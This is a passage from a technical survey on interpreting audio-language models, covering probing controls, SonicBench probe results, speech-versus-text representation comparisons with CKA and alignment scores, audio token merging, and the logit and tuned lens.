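For audio, the random labels can be assigned to recordings instead of words. Suppose a researcher cuts each of 200 recordings into ten clips, then trains probes on five clips from each recording and tests them on the other five. A linear probe identifies dogs with 90% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reaches 92%. She then tosses a coin for each recording to label all its clips "dog" or "no dog". On these labels, the linear probe scores 62% and the larger probe 88%. Selectivity is therefore 90 − 62 = 28 points for the linear probe and 92 − 88 = 4 points for the larger one. The larger probe could have got most of its original score by recognising recordings, although it may well have used information about dogs.

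In Hewitt and Liang's measurements, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Dropout, a common method of preventing overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

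Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The first layer may make individual words easier to identify. Most layer-by-layer studies of audio compare only accuracy, so a peak in an early layer could similarly occur because that layer makes speakers or recordings easier to identify.

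If the researcher in the dog example tests only on new recordings, both control scores should fall to about 50%, because the probe has no way to predict coin-toss labels for recordings it wasn't trained on. Splitting by recording therefore prevents this kind of memorising, but it also makes this control uninformative, so other controls are more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies text models in which some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe might only detect the position. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between individual states and their outcomes. In a study of emotion, shuffling the labels among each speaker's own clips would similarly preserve the proportion of that speaker's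 clips labelled angry while breaking the link between individual clips and their labels.

Two papers question the random-label control itself. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it one fixed label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a task is best solved by pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. When the same probes were given the hidden states of a random model, their control accuracy dropped substantially, so it also depends on the representation. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe, but it doesn't measure how much information a layer contains.

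Another comparison uses a copy of the model with random weights. Belinkov notes that probes can decode a good deal of information even from the vectors of random networks. This is unsurprising for audio, since an untrained encoder still transforms loud and soft recordings differently. A probe's score on a trained encoder is evidence of learning only if it is higher than the score on the random copy.

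### Decodable does not mean used

Belinkov also warns that a probe's success does not show that the model uses the probed information. He cites an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting representations.

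An encoder may preserve information about a dog's bark only because nothing in its training removed it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers and as a source of hypotheses. They reject two common inferences, that a model uses what a probe can decode and that a property is missing because a probe fails to decode it. The second error gets less attention, but it is important for audio.

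### Speech: 99% accuracy on Mandarin tones

In Mandarin, the syllable "ba" means "father" with a high falling pitch (Tone 4) and "to take" with a low falling pitch (Tone 3). Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, probed for this difference in wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech encoder with convolutional layers followed by 12 transformer layers. They used one version trained only on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin and another that was trained further on speech recognition.

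Their design avoids most of the problems above. They averaged hidden states over a single syllable instead of a whole recording, used equal numbers of the two tones, and trained linear probes on 7,200 syllables from 36 speakers. On four other speakers, the probes scored 82% at the output of the convolutional layers and up to 99% in the higher transformer layers. The deeper layers apparently make the tones easier to separate.

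Kirby and colleagues then tested whether the probes' predictions shift with the preceding tone, as human listeners' judgments do. The pitch of a Mandarin syllable changes with the tone before it, and listeners compensate. After a tone that ends high, they are more likely to hear an ambiguous syllable as Tone 3. The researchers altered recordings to create about 192,000 syllables, with pitch movements ranging in 14 steps from a clear Tone 4 to a clear Tone 3. Some followed another syllable and some stood alone.

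The probes showed some compensation when there was a preceding syllable, most strongly in the eighth transformer layer of the version trained on speech recognition, where the responses looked most like those of human listeners. The probes failed on isolated syllables. Human listeners' judgments shifted from one tone to the other as the pitch changed, but probes on the speech-recognition version mostly classified the syllables as Tone 4 regardless of pitch.

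The likely reason is a mismatch between training and test. During training, each syllable came from a whole sentence, and the encoder had mixed information from the rest of the sentence into the syllable's vectors. The probes may have learned to rely partly on that context, for example on traces of the surrounding words that make one tone more likely than the other, and they lost much of their accuracy when it was removed. A score of 99% on new speakers is therefore good evidence that the hidden states distinguish the tones in ordinary sentences, but not that they represent tone in a way that works in any setting. Kirby and colleagues conclude that the tones are "accessible" in the hidden states, a more modest claim than that the model "encodes" them.

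### Music: notes early, instruments in the middle

If an encoder builds complex properties out of simple ones, probes for simple properties should do best in early layers and probes for complex ones in later layers. Gautam (2026) tested this on four audio networks in *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks*, using three music tasks and three speech tasks. Three of the networks were convolutional: VGGish, MobileNetV3 and the audio encoder of CLAP, a model that matches sounds with written descriptions. The fourth was the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST).

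The convolutional networks followed the expected order. Accuracy on naming a musical note peaked in early layers, while recognising the genre of a piece or counting the speakers in a recording depended on deeper ones. AST followed this order less closely. Its accuracy on naming notes was also highest in the earliest layers and then declined, but its accuracy on counting speakers was about the same at every depth.

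Gautam attributes the weaker order in AST to its attention mechanism, which can connect distant parts of a spectrogram from the first layer on. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so a network needs several layers to cover a long stretch of sound. Genre may therefore depend on depth partly because it takes a longer stretch to recognise. When Gautam cut all recordings to one second for CLAP, accuracy on the complex tasks levelled off in earlier layers but the general order remained, so the length of the stretch seems to explain only part of the pattern.

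Some of these results, including those for AST, come from k-nearest-neighbour classification, which trains no weights. It gives a recording the most common label among the k training recordings with the most similar vectors. The findings are easier to trust because such a simple classifier has little room to learn the task itself. However, it can miss a property represented in only a small part of each vector.

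In a second experiment, Gautam trained an AST to recognise only genres and then probed it for instruments. For each instrument, the probes used 250 recordings with it and 250 without, and Gautam repeated the test with 100 random samples. Accuracy for guitar, violin and piano rose from the early layers and peaked in the middle layers. Training on genres had evidently also taught the network to distinguish instruments.

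An experiment on the same network shows why a successful probe cannot establish that the network uses the information the probe detects. Gautam added or subtracted a vector for an instrument inside the network and observed the effect on its genre predictions. Adding the guitar vector in later layers made "rock-metal" more likely, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The piano vector had no strong or consistent effect on any of the three genres compared, although the probes for piano had succeeded. Piano is not closely tied to any one genre, so information about it may have been of little use for predicting genre.

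These networks don't generate text, and none of the six tasks involves environmental sound, even though CLAP and AST are popular encoders for it. The results show where notes and instruments are easiest to decode in audio classifiers like these, but not whether a large encoder trained mainly on speech, like the one in Qwen3-Omni, represents them in a similar order.

### SonicBench: twelve physical attributes

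To tell sounds such as barks, engines and rain apart, a model needs physical properties such as pitch, loudness and duration. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well 36 systems judge twelve of these properties in *SonicBench*. They then probed the encoders of eight of the models to see whether wrong answers come from missing information.

SonicBench has 100 recognition questions and 100 comparison questions for each attribute, 2,400 in total. In a recognition question, the model receives one four-second clip and must choose between two descriptions, such as high or low pitch. In a comparison question, it receives two such clips, separated by half a second of silence, and must identify, for example, which is louder. Sun and colleagues generated the sounds with a program that changes one attribute while keeping the others as constant as possible. They made the differences much larger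 than the smallest ones people can hear. Three listeners averaged 91% on a sample of 240 questions.

The best model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%. Kimi-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67%, Qwen2.5-Omni 65% and Qwen2-Audio 52%. About half of the systems scored close to chance (50%). No model exceeded 60% on velocity, direction or distance. Turning on a reasoning mode raised MiMo-Audio's score from 59% to 64%, but the two other models with such a mode showed no clear improvement.

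Audio Flamingo 3, which answered three-quarters of the MMAU questions correctly in the test by Foo and colleagues, scored 49% here. It scored between 46% and 51% on each of the twelve attributes, roughly what a model would get by always choosing the same letter. The paper documents such a habit in another model, MiMo-Audio, which without its reasoning mode chose option A for over 90% of the counting questions, even when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Scores near 50% may therefore reflect how a model chooses letters as much as its ability to perceive the audio.

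People found comparison easier than recognition, averaging 95% on comparison questions and 88% on recognition questions. The models were no better at comparison than at recognition. Models that did well on one kind of question did about equally well on the other, with a correlation of 0.97 across models.

### What probes find in the encoders

For the probes, Sun and colleagues used the final output of each encoder. Their probe maps every vector to 256 numbers, averages these over time and applies a second matrix to get scores for the two answers. The paper describes no nonlinear step in between, so the two matrices combine into one:

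B · average(A hₜ + a) + b = (BA) h̄ + (Ba + b)

This is the linear probe on an averaged vector described at the start of this section. The researchers trained a separate probe for each attribute and question type on half of the 100 questions and evaluated it on the other half.

Each probe was tested on only fifty questions. Random guessing would often score between 36% and 64% on a test that short, so a single result of 60% means little. The average over all 24 probes for an encoder covers 1,200 questions and is accurate to about three points either way. These averages range from 63% to 69% across eleven encoders, so every encoder clearly preserves some of the physical information. Six of the eight full models scored below the probes on their encoders.

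The table compares percentage scores for listeners, probes and the models' own answers on the recognition questions. One of the paper's tables appears to have swapped the labels for timbre and texture, since its scores for the full models match the other tables only when those labels are switched. The figures here follow the other tables.

| Attribute | Listeners | Qwen2-Audio encoder, probe | Qwen2-Audio, answers | Qwen3-Omni encoder, probe | Qwen3-Omni, answers |
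|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 87 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 90 |
| Brightness | 93 | 98 | 49 | 88 | 83 |
| Loudness | 77 | 82 | 47 | 88 | 70 |
| Velocity | 83 | 66 | 54 | 70 | 49 |
| Duration | 83 | 100 | 50 | 94 | 80 |
| Tempo | 77 | 60 | 51 | 58 | 64 |
| Direction | 83 | 76 | 48 | 74 | 49 |
| Distance | 73 | 62 | 52 | 60 | 42 |
| Reverberation | 100 | 98 | 50 | 100 | 83 |
| Texture | 100 | 52 | 67 | 58 | 98 |
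| Timbre | 93 | 56 | 60 | 56 | 75 |
| Counting | 100 | 52 | 47 | 58 | 99 |

The clearest results are Qwen2-Audio's for pitch, brightness, duration and reverberation, where the probes score 96% or more but the model's answers are no better than guessing. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 test questions per probe. The encoder's output contains the information about these attributes, and the fault lies later, in the projector or the decoder. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion about current models in general.

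The probe has one advantage over the model, which is that it is trained on 50 labelled examples and can learn from them the cutoff between "low" and "high" pitch. The model is given only the question. Comparison questions need no such cutoff, and on those the gap for Qwen2-Audio is much smaller, with the probes averaging 58% and the model's answers 52%. Some of the gap on recognition questions may therefore arise because the model isn't told what the benchmark counts as high or long.

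The encoder results also help show how much information Whisper lost by being trained to produce transcripts. Reverberation makes no difference to a transcript, yet probes on two versions of Whisper's encoder both scored 100% on recognising it. Across all attributes, probes on Whisper large-v2 averaged 67%, and those on BEATs, an encoder for general sound, averaged 63%. Whisper seems to keep at least as much of this physical information as BEATs. It did worse on tempo, where probes on both Whisper versions scored about 50% on recognition and a probe on Dasheng, another general audio encoder, scored 86%.

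The direction result calls for more suspicion. Whisper's probes scored 68% on recognising direction, even though its input has a single channel and any difference between the left and right channels is lost before the encoder. The probes may have relied on another cue, such as an echo or a change in tone colour, that happened to go with one of the two answers. The paper's tables of probe results include no controls with random labels or an untrained encoder, which could have helped to check this.

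### Where the probes fail and the model succeeds

The last three rows of the table show the opposite pattern. Qwen3-Omni answered 98% of the texture questions and 99% of the counting questions correctly, while the probes on its encoder scored 58% on both. The decoder receives the sound only through the encoder and the projector, so the encoder's output must have contained information that the probes failed to detect. There may have been too few examples to learn the right direction, averaging may have removed the information, or detecting it may have required a nonlinear classifier.

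This also undermines the paper's conclusion that the encoders lack a mechanism for comparing two parts of a recording. Sun and colleagues infer this from probes on the eleven encoders, which averaged 69–75% on recognition but only 53–64% on comparison, and they recommend changes to how developers train encoders. But on the comparison questions about brightness, Qwen3-Omni answered 92% correctly, while the probe on its encoder scored 52%. An encoder only needs to describe each clip, since the decoder can compare them through attention.

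The averaging step alone could explain the probes' failure. If the encoder's vectors don't already combine brightness with position, a bright clip followed by a dull one has the same average as the reverse order, and the probe can't tell them apart. Some encoders apparently do combine the two to a degree, since a probe on Whisper large-v3 scored 84% on the same comparison. A fairer test would average each clip separately and give the probe both vectors, so that it could subtract one from the other.

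More flexible probes might detect more information in the hidden states, but they would again risk learning the task themselves. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) reports that larger probes also need more training data, and 50 examples may be too few. SonicBench's sound generator could supply thousands more, which would also reduce the uncertainty in each score.

### Music and mixed recordings inside the full model

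None of these experiments probed the language decoder of an audio-language model, which leaves a large gap for music. Gautam's evidence on notes, instruments and genres comes from classifiers, and SonicBench covers pitch, tempo and timbre only up to the encoder's output. Neither tests keys or chords. The encoder results don't show whether a decoder preserves information about the instruments in a recording through all its layers or loses it in the first few.

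Probing is also difficult when a recording contains several sounds at once. Sun and colleagues chose sounds with verifiable labels over unrestricted recordings because precise physical labels for unrestricted recordings are expensive and prone to error. In the clip with the woman, the dog and the train, a researcher could probe separately for barking, the speaker's mood or the size of the room, but no such probe covers an open-ended question like where the woman is probably standing.

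Even in labeled recordings of real scenes, sounds tend to occur together. Barks often come with wind and footsteps, so the researcher would need recordings of barks indoors and of parks without dogs to find out what her probe detects. For short sounds, she would also need to know when each one occurs, so that she could probe the ten vectors that cover the bark instead of an average over the whole clip, which is mostly the woman's voice.

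## Comparing speech and text representations layer by layer

Probes need labelled recordings, but speech representations can also be compared with those of the same words in text. A user can say or type "Which animal barks?" to an audio-language model, and the same decoder layers process both versions. When only the words matter, the model should give the same answer to both. Researchers compare the hidden states from the two versions to see whether the model reaches the same internal state, and whether any difference explains why it answers spoken questions less accurately.

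### The gap between spoken and typed questions

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) gave spoken questions to audio-language models and written versions of the same questions to the text-only models that the audio models were built from. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.1 points lower than its text-only parent on average across six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, but 19.7 points lower on mathematics. For Kimi-Audio, the gaps were 3.5 and 29.2 points.

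Comparing an audio-language model's speech scores with the original language model's text scores mixes two effects, because training on audio can also make a model worse at text. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, separated these effects by training four language models on audio, each once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, to produce eight models. They tested the models on VoiceBench, a collection of spoken questions and instructions. Scores on typed input fell by an average of 8.8 points after training, and the trained models scored another 16.5 points lower on speech than on text. About two-thirds of the total loss therefore came from the switch to speech.

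Unclear recordings don't fully explain the gap between speech and text accuracy. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,000 reasoning questions from BBH (BIG-Bench Hard). The model answered 74.1% correctly from text and 61.5% from speech. Given Whisper's transcripts of the recordings, it scored 71.5%, even though about 5% of the transcribed words were wrong. In a separate run, the gap was zero on navigation questions and 37.6 points on "web of lies" questions, which contain chains of claims such as "Jamey tells the truth. Raymond says Jamey lies."

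### Direction, distance and CKA

The simplest way to compare two hidden states x and y is to measure the angle or the distance between them:

cosine similarity = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Euclidean distance = ‖x − y‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine similarity of 1, but the distance between them is 45.

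Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of vectors. Suppose a spoken sentence and its typed version each provide N vectors, matched in pairs. The speech vectors form the rows of a matrix X and the text vectors form the rows of Y, after subtracting each set's average vector. The table K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every speech vector with every other, and L = YYᵀ does the same for text. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables:

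CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is high when positions that resemble each other in the spoken version also resemble each other in the typed version.

A small example shows what this leaves out. Take three speech vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), whose average is already zero. Their dot products are

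K =
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The squares of the entries add up to 10, so ‖K‖ = √10. Now let each text vector be ten times as long as its speech vector. Every dot product grows a hundredfold, so L = 100K and

CKA = (100 × 10) / (√10 × 100√10) = 1

The distances between matching vectors are 9, 9 and 12.7, but CKA is still perfect.

Rotation doesn't change CKA either. If the text vectors are the speech vectors rotated by 90 degrees, they are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Their dot products with each other stay the same, so CKA is again 1, but every matching pair now has a cosine similarity of 0. The output head's scores do depend on direction. If its row for "dog" were (1, 0), the first speech vector would give "dog" a score of 1 and the first text vector would give it a score of 0. Two sets of hidden states with a CKA of 1 can therefore still lead to different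 answers.

### Matching sequences of different lengths

"The train leaves at nine" takes up about five positions as text and 50 in Qwen2-Audio when spoken over two seconds. In their simplest comparison, Xiang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by averaging the speech vectors and text vectors separately at a layer and comparing the two averages, which removes word order. CKA requires matched pairs, so Hsu and colleagues use dynamic time warping to create them.

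This method starts with a cost c(i, j) for matching speech position i to text position j, here one minus their cosine similarity. It then finds the cheapest path from the start of both sequences to the end of both, without ever moving backwards. The lowest total cost D of reaching a pair is

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

Each step of the path advances in the speech, in the text or in both. If the path matches speech positions 11 to 20 with "train", Hsu and colleagues average those ten vectors into one row of X. They find the path once for each question, using a single layer, and reuse it to compare all the other layers.

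### Closer in direction, smaller gaps

Xiang and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between speech and text representations rises with depth in all eight of their models, and rises at every layer as training continues. Euclidean distance also rises with depth. They conclude that the representations converge in direction but diverge in magnitude.

The conclusion about direction follows from their measurements, but the one about magnitude needs more evidence. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 10 apart. If both grow to length 100 and their cosine similarity rises to 0.8, they are 63 apart, even though their lengths are still equal. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth. In LLaMA-Omni, another open speech model, Hsu and colleagues measured lengths of about 5 at the eighth layer and 40–45 at the last. Each layer rescales its input before using it, and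 after this step the speech vectors at the last layer were only 4–5% longer than the text vectors. At least some of the growing distance probably comes from speech and text vectors both getting longer.

Similarity also correlated with performance. For each checkpoint saved during training, Xiang and colleagues averaged cosine similarity over all layers and compared it with the gap between text and speech scores. Similarity accounted for 75% of the variation in the gap among the LoRA models (R² = 0.75) and 39% among the fully fine-tuned models.

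However, these copies are not independent, because several come from each training run. The gap for the LoRA-trained Llama-3.2-3B shrank from 53.2 to 30.6 points during training while similarity rose, but anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with the gap. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B ended with a smaller gap than its LoRA counterpart (10.9 points against 19.0) because it had become worse at text, and it scored lower on speech (48.3% against 51.0%).

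### The Alignment Path Score

An average over a whole sentence can hide a single badly represented word. Xiang and colleagues therefore also compared individual positions. At each layer, they looked for the speech position most similar to each word piece of the typed version. They didn't require these positions to be in order, but most were, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the order of the word pieces and the order of their matches. The Alignment Path Score averages the similarities of these best matches:

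APS = (1 / LT) Σ_l Σ_j max_i cos(s_i, t_j)

L is the number of layers, T is the number of word pieces, and s_i and t_j are the speech and text vectors at layer l. In the LoRA models, the score accounted for 81% of the variation in the gap, compared with 75% for the sentence averages. With full fine-tuning, the score did about as poorly as the averages. The paper calls alignment at this level the key mechanism of speech understanding, which is a strong claim to base on a six-percentage-point improvement in a correlation.

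To test for a causal effect, Xiang and colleagues turned the three worst-matched speech vectors in each question towards their text counterparts without changing the vectors' lengths. Accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 45.8% to 49.2% in the LoRA-trained Llama-3.1-8B and from 38.9% to 40.5% in the LoRA-trained Qwen2.5-7B. In the fully fine-tuned models, accuracy rose by 5.1 points for Qwen but fell by 3.6 points for Llama. Matching the vectors' lengths instead of their directions lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings.

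Direction matters more than length in these tests, but the edit also gives the model the correct word. In one example, a model mistook "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered that people there speak English. After the edit turned a vector towards the typed word "Brittany", the model correctly named Breton. The improvement therefore does not show that aligning the vectors helps in itself. Turning the vectors towards words from an unrelated question would be a useful control.

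### Similar states, different answers

Hsu and colleagues used CKA to compare a model's representations of the spoken version at every layer with its representations of the typed version at every layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, another open model, similarity was low in the early layers and high in a broad band of middle layers. On SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of a multiple-choice knowledge test, each speech layer in this band was about equally similar to six text layers.

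When the researchers shuffled the text positions, CKA in the band dropped and the band narrowed. This rules out some trivial causes, but the way they matched the positions could still inflate the result. They chose the dynamic time warping path to maximise similarity at layer 10 or layer 20, both inside the band. Shuffling breaks up these selected pairs, so it doesn't measure how much the selection contributed. Another control avoids the path by taking one vector from each of 100 questions and testing whether CKA is higher when spoken and typed questions are correctly paired than when they are mismatched. Only one of four combinations of model and benchmark met all the paper's criteria in this test. The middle layers may well represent speech and text similarly, but the evidence that they do so for the content of individual questions is mixed.

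Hsu and colleagues then tested whether the model forms its answers in the same way from speech and text. They applied the model's output head at the answer position in each layer and measured the margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Of the 1,000 BBH questions, the model answered 508 correctly from both versions, 233 only from text, 107 only from speech and 152 from neither. In the last six layers, the text margin was 0.14 higher than the speech margin for questions the model got right only from text, and 0.23 lower for those it got right only from speech.

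Some difference is unsurprising because the groups depend on the outcome. It is more interesting that the margins separate so late, after the layers in which speech and text look similar. But this does not prove that the speech and text representations were equivalent in the middle layers. The output head reveals a difference only if it already changes the scores of the candidate answers. If the model confuses two names in a "web of lies" question, the error may affect only a few positions out of a hundred and barely lower CKA. It may also leave the scores for "yes" and "no" unchanged until a later layer uses the names to determine who is lying.

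An experiment on attention gave clearer causal evidence. In the last six layers, attention from the answer position was spread over many more positions for speech than for text. When Hsu and colleagues concentrated the attention on fewer speech positions, the gap between the two candidate answers' scores grew slightly in all four versions of the test, regardless of which answer was correct. The experiment therefore shows that attention in these layers affects how strongly the model prefers an answer, but not that it causes the errors.

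### How the two findings fit together

Xiang and colleagues found that greater similarity between speech and text representations goes with a smaller performance gap, while Hsu and colleagues found that similar states can still lead to different answers. Both can be true. Similarity and accuracy should rise together as an untrained projector learns to produce vectors the decoder can use. A trained model may still make errors that depend on small differences, which an average over a whole sentence would hide.

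Similarity is a poor guide to the gap between speech and text scores when comparing different models, though. Hsu and colleagues measured CKA between 0.40 and 0.66 across LLaMA-Omni's layer pairs on SpeechMMLU, yet the model scored about 59 points lower on speech than on text. In the middle layers of Qwen2-Audio, CKA stayed at or below 0.07, but the gap was smaller, at 43 points. Some of LLaMA-Omni's gap is due to answers in the wrong format, but the comparison is still hard to reconcile with a rule that higher similarity means a smaller gap.

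The two papers also disagree about Qwen2-Audio. Xiang and colleagues describe its similarity patterns as highly consistent with those of their own models, while Hsu and colleagues found no middle band and call its problem a "representation failure". Their different similarity measures could explain this. If all hidden states at a layer share a large common component, the averaged hidden states of any two sentences will have a high cosine similarity, even if the sentences are unrelated. CKA subtracts this component before comparing. The papers also used different questions, so the measures may not be the only reason.

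Making speech representations more similar to text representations does not always help. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted the speech vectors at the input of Qwen2.5-Omni to have the same mean and spread as text vectors, the model's accuracy on BBH fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. The adjustment made the overall statistics more similar, but the decoder had learned to work with the original ones.

### Whether the projected vectors form a transcript

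Before the first decoder layer, the projected vectors share a space with the vectors for written word pieces, so each projected vector can be compared with the vocabulary. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) found the word piece nearest to each projected vector by cosine similarity, after subtracting the vocabulary's average vector. They checked whether these pieces matched the spoken word, its translation, its sound, or a word with a related meaning. They studied SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal with speech in 12 languages.

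Most of the nearest pieces were English, whatever the language of the recording. For the French sentence "il est mort à osaka mardi" ("he died in Osaka on Tuesday"), the matches included "him", "died" and "Sunday". SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio often gave translations or related words like these. Phi-4-Multimodal more often gave fragments that sounded like parts of the spoken word, such as "PO", "ce" and "base" for the French word "possible".

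The researchers suggest that the encoders' training explains the difference. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, which was trained both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, while Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder was trained only to transcribe. This is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of translation training.

At most about half of the words were decipherable by any of the four criteria, and the test for sound was lenient. A word passed if about half of its speech sounds appeared in order among the matches, and one word may span nine of Qwen2-Audio's vectors, giving it nine chances to match. Repeating the test with shuffled words would show how many pass by luck. But a vector can also carry information about a word without lying closest to any particular word piece. The projected vectors are best described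 as partly text-like, to a degree that depends on the model.

Speech and text representations can become more alike inside the decoder. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models trained on sentences that switch between speech and writing. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states that each word produced in written text, then searched for the averages nearest to the speech hidden states. The correct word was among the ten nearest at some layer and position for 59–72% of words in synthetic speech and 40–52% in natural recordings. Words of similar frequency that the speaker hadn't said matched far less often. The models were not trained to transcribe speech. However, they take in speech as discrete symbols and can also generate it, so the result may not apply to models with the common design.

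### Redundant audio positions

Speech also uses more positions than text for the same words. In *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?*, Xiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed or merged audio positions at one decoder layer at a time and had the model transcribe the recording. The table gives Qwen2-Audio's word error rate, in percent, when they merged positions within each word and kept about a quarter or half of the total. The table caps the errors for each recording at the number of words it contains, because models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly. Without merging, the error rate was 1.65%.

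| Positions kept | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 58.2 | 56.2 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 48% | 11.6 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

A second experiment merged neighbouring vectors whenever their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, regardless of word boundaries. At layer 30 of 32, this left 5.18% of the audio positions, and the error rate was still 1.64%. A ten-second clip would keep about 13 of its 250 vectors, fewer than the number of words most people say in that time.

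Xiang and colleagues conclude that deep layers contain extreme redundancy. However, merging at layer 30 affects only the layers after it, so earlier layers can still use all the audio positions when the model generates each word of the transcript. The error rate may stay low because the last two layers hardly depend on the audio, rather than because 13 vectors contain the whole sentence. Removing every audio position at layer 30 would help distinguish these explanations. The results for early layers are easier to interpret, since losing positions there causes errors that the rest of the model can't correct.

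If redundancy caused the gap between speech and text, reducing the redundancy should close the gap. Hsu and colleagues merged audio positions across the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and tested the model on the 1,000 BBH questions. Merging corrected 139 wrong answers but made 154 right answers wrong. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected 151 answers and made 129 wrong, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

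### Sounds that have no typed version

All of these comparisons treat the typed sentence as the target, which makes sense only when only the words matter. If a spoken sentence produced the same hidden states as its typed version whatever the tone of voice, the similarity scores would be perfect, but the model would have lost the speaker's mood. On the reasoning questions of MMSU, some of which depend on stress, pauses or emotion, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone. Part of that difference came from 257 typed questions to which the model gave no readable answer.

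Cui and colleagues built TextPro-SLM, which gives its language model a transcript and, separately, a single vector that summarises how the person spoke. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.7 points below its text-only parent on the six general benchmarks and 5.0 points below it on mathematics. It averaged 64.8% on questions about emotion, gender, age and accent, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. It was also trained partly to imitate the parent model's answers, so the improvement does not come from the input format alone.

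A dog's bark has no exact written equivalent. A researcher could compare it with the caption "a dog barks", but "an animal makes a short, loud noise" also describes the recording and would produce different hidden states. Music has the same problem. The redundancy results don't cover these sounds, because Xiang and colleagues tested only transcription, translation and spoken questions. Merging that preserves the transcript could still average a 0.4-second bark into the surrounding speech.

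## Reading hidden states through the model's own vocabulary

The logit lens applies the decoder's output head to a hidden state from any layer, not only the last, and lists the words with the highest scores. Researchers can use it on sounds that have no typed version, such as a bark, because the output head has a row for "dog". The method requires no labelled recordings or training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for the text model GPT-2. Hsu and colleagues used it to compare the scores of right and wrong answers layer by layer.

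### From a hidden state to a list of words

Because each decoder layer adds to a running vector, the final vector is the hidden state at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions and treats the hidden state h_ℓ as if it were already the last one:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling step the model normally applies just before the output head W_U. Researchers often use ranks instead of probabilities because the overall size of the scores changes from layer to layer. The word piece with the highest score has rank 1.

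Suppose a researcher applies the lens at one of the positions that cover the bark, in a decoder with 48 layers. An invented readout might look like this:

| Layer | Highest-ranked word pieces | Rank of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "ing", ",", "pre" | 48,210 |
| 12 | "sudden", "loud", "ab" | 3,150 |
| 20 | "animal", "bark", "puppy" | 14 |
| 30 | "dog", "狗" (Chinese for "dog"), "barking" | 1 |
| 44 | "dog", "barks", "and" | 1 |

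The word "dog" is easy to read from layer 30 onward. The result for layer 3 is ambiguous because the hidden state may not yet distinguish dogs from other sounds, or may distinguish them along a direction that doesn't match the "dog" row of the output head.

### Why the lens can misread early layers

Rotation can hide a word from the output head, as in the two-number example for CKA. If the head's row for "dog" is (1, 0) but the decoder represents a dog as (0, 1) until later layers rotate that vector to (1, 0), the lens won't show "dog" at layer 3.

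Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found signs of such drift in text models. The further apart two layers were, the less alike were the directions along which their hidden states varied. The logit lens also favoured some words over others regardless of the text, and in two of the models its top word in more than half the layers was often just the input word. Their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

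tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

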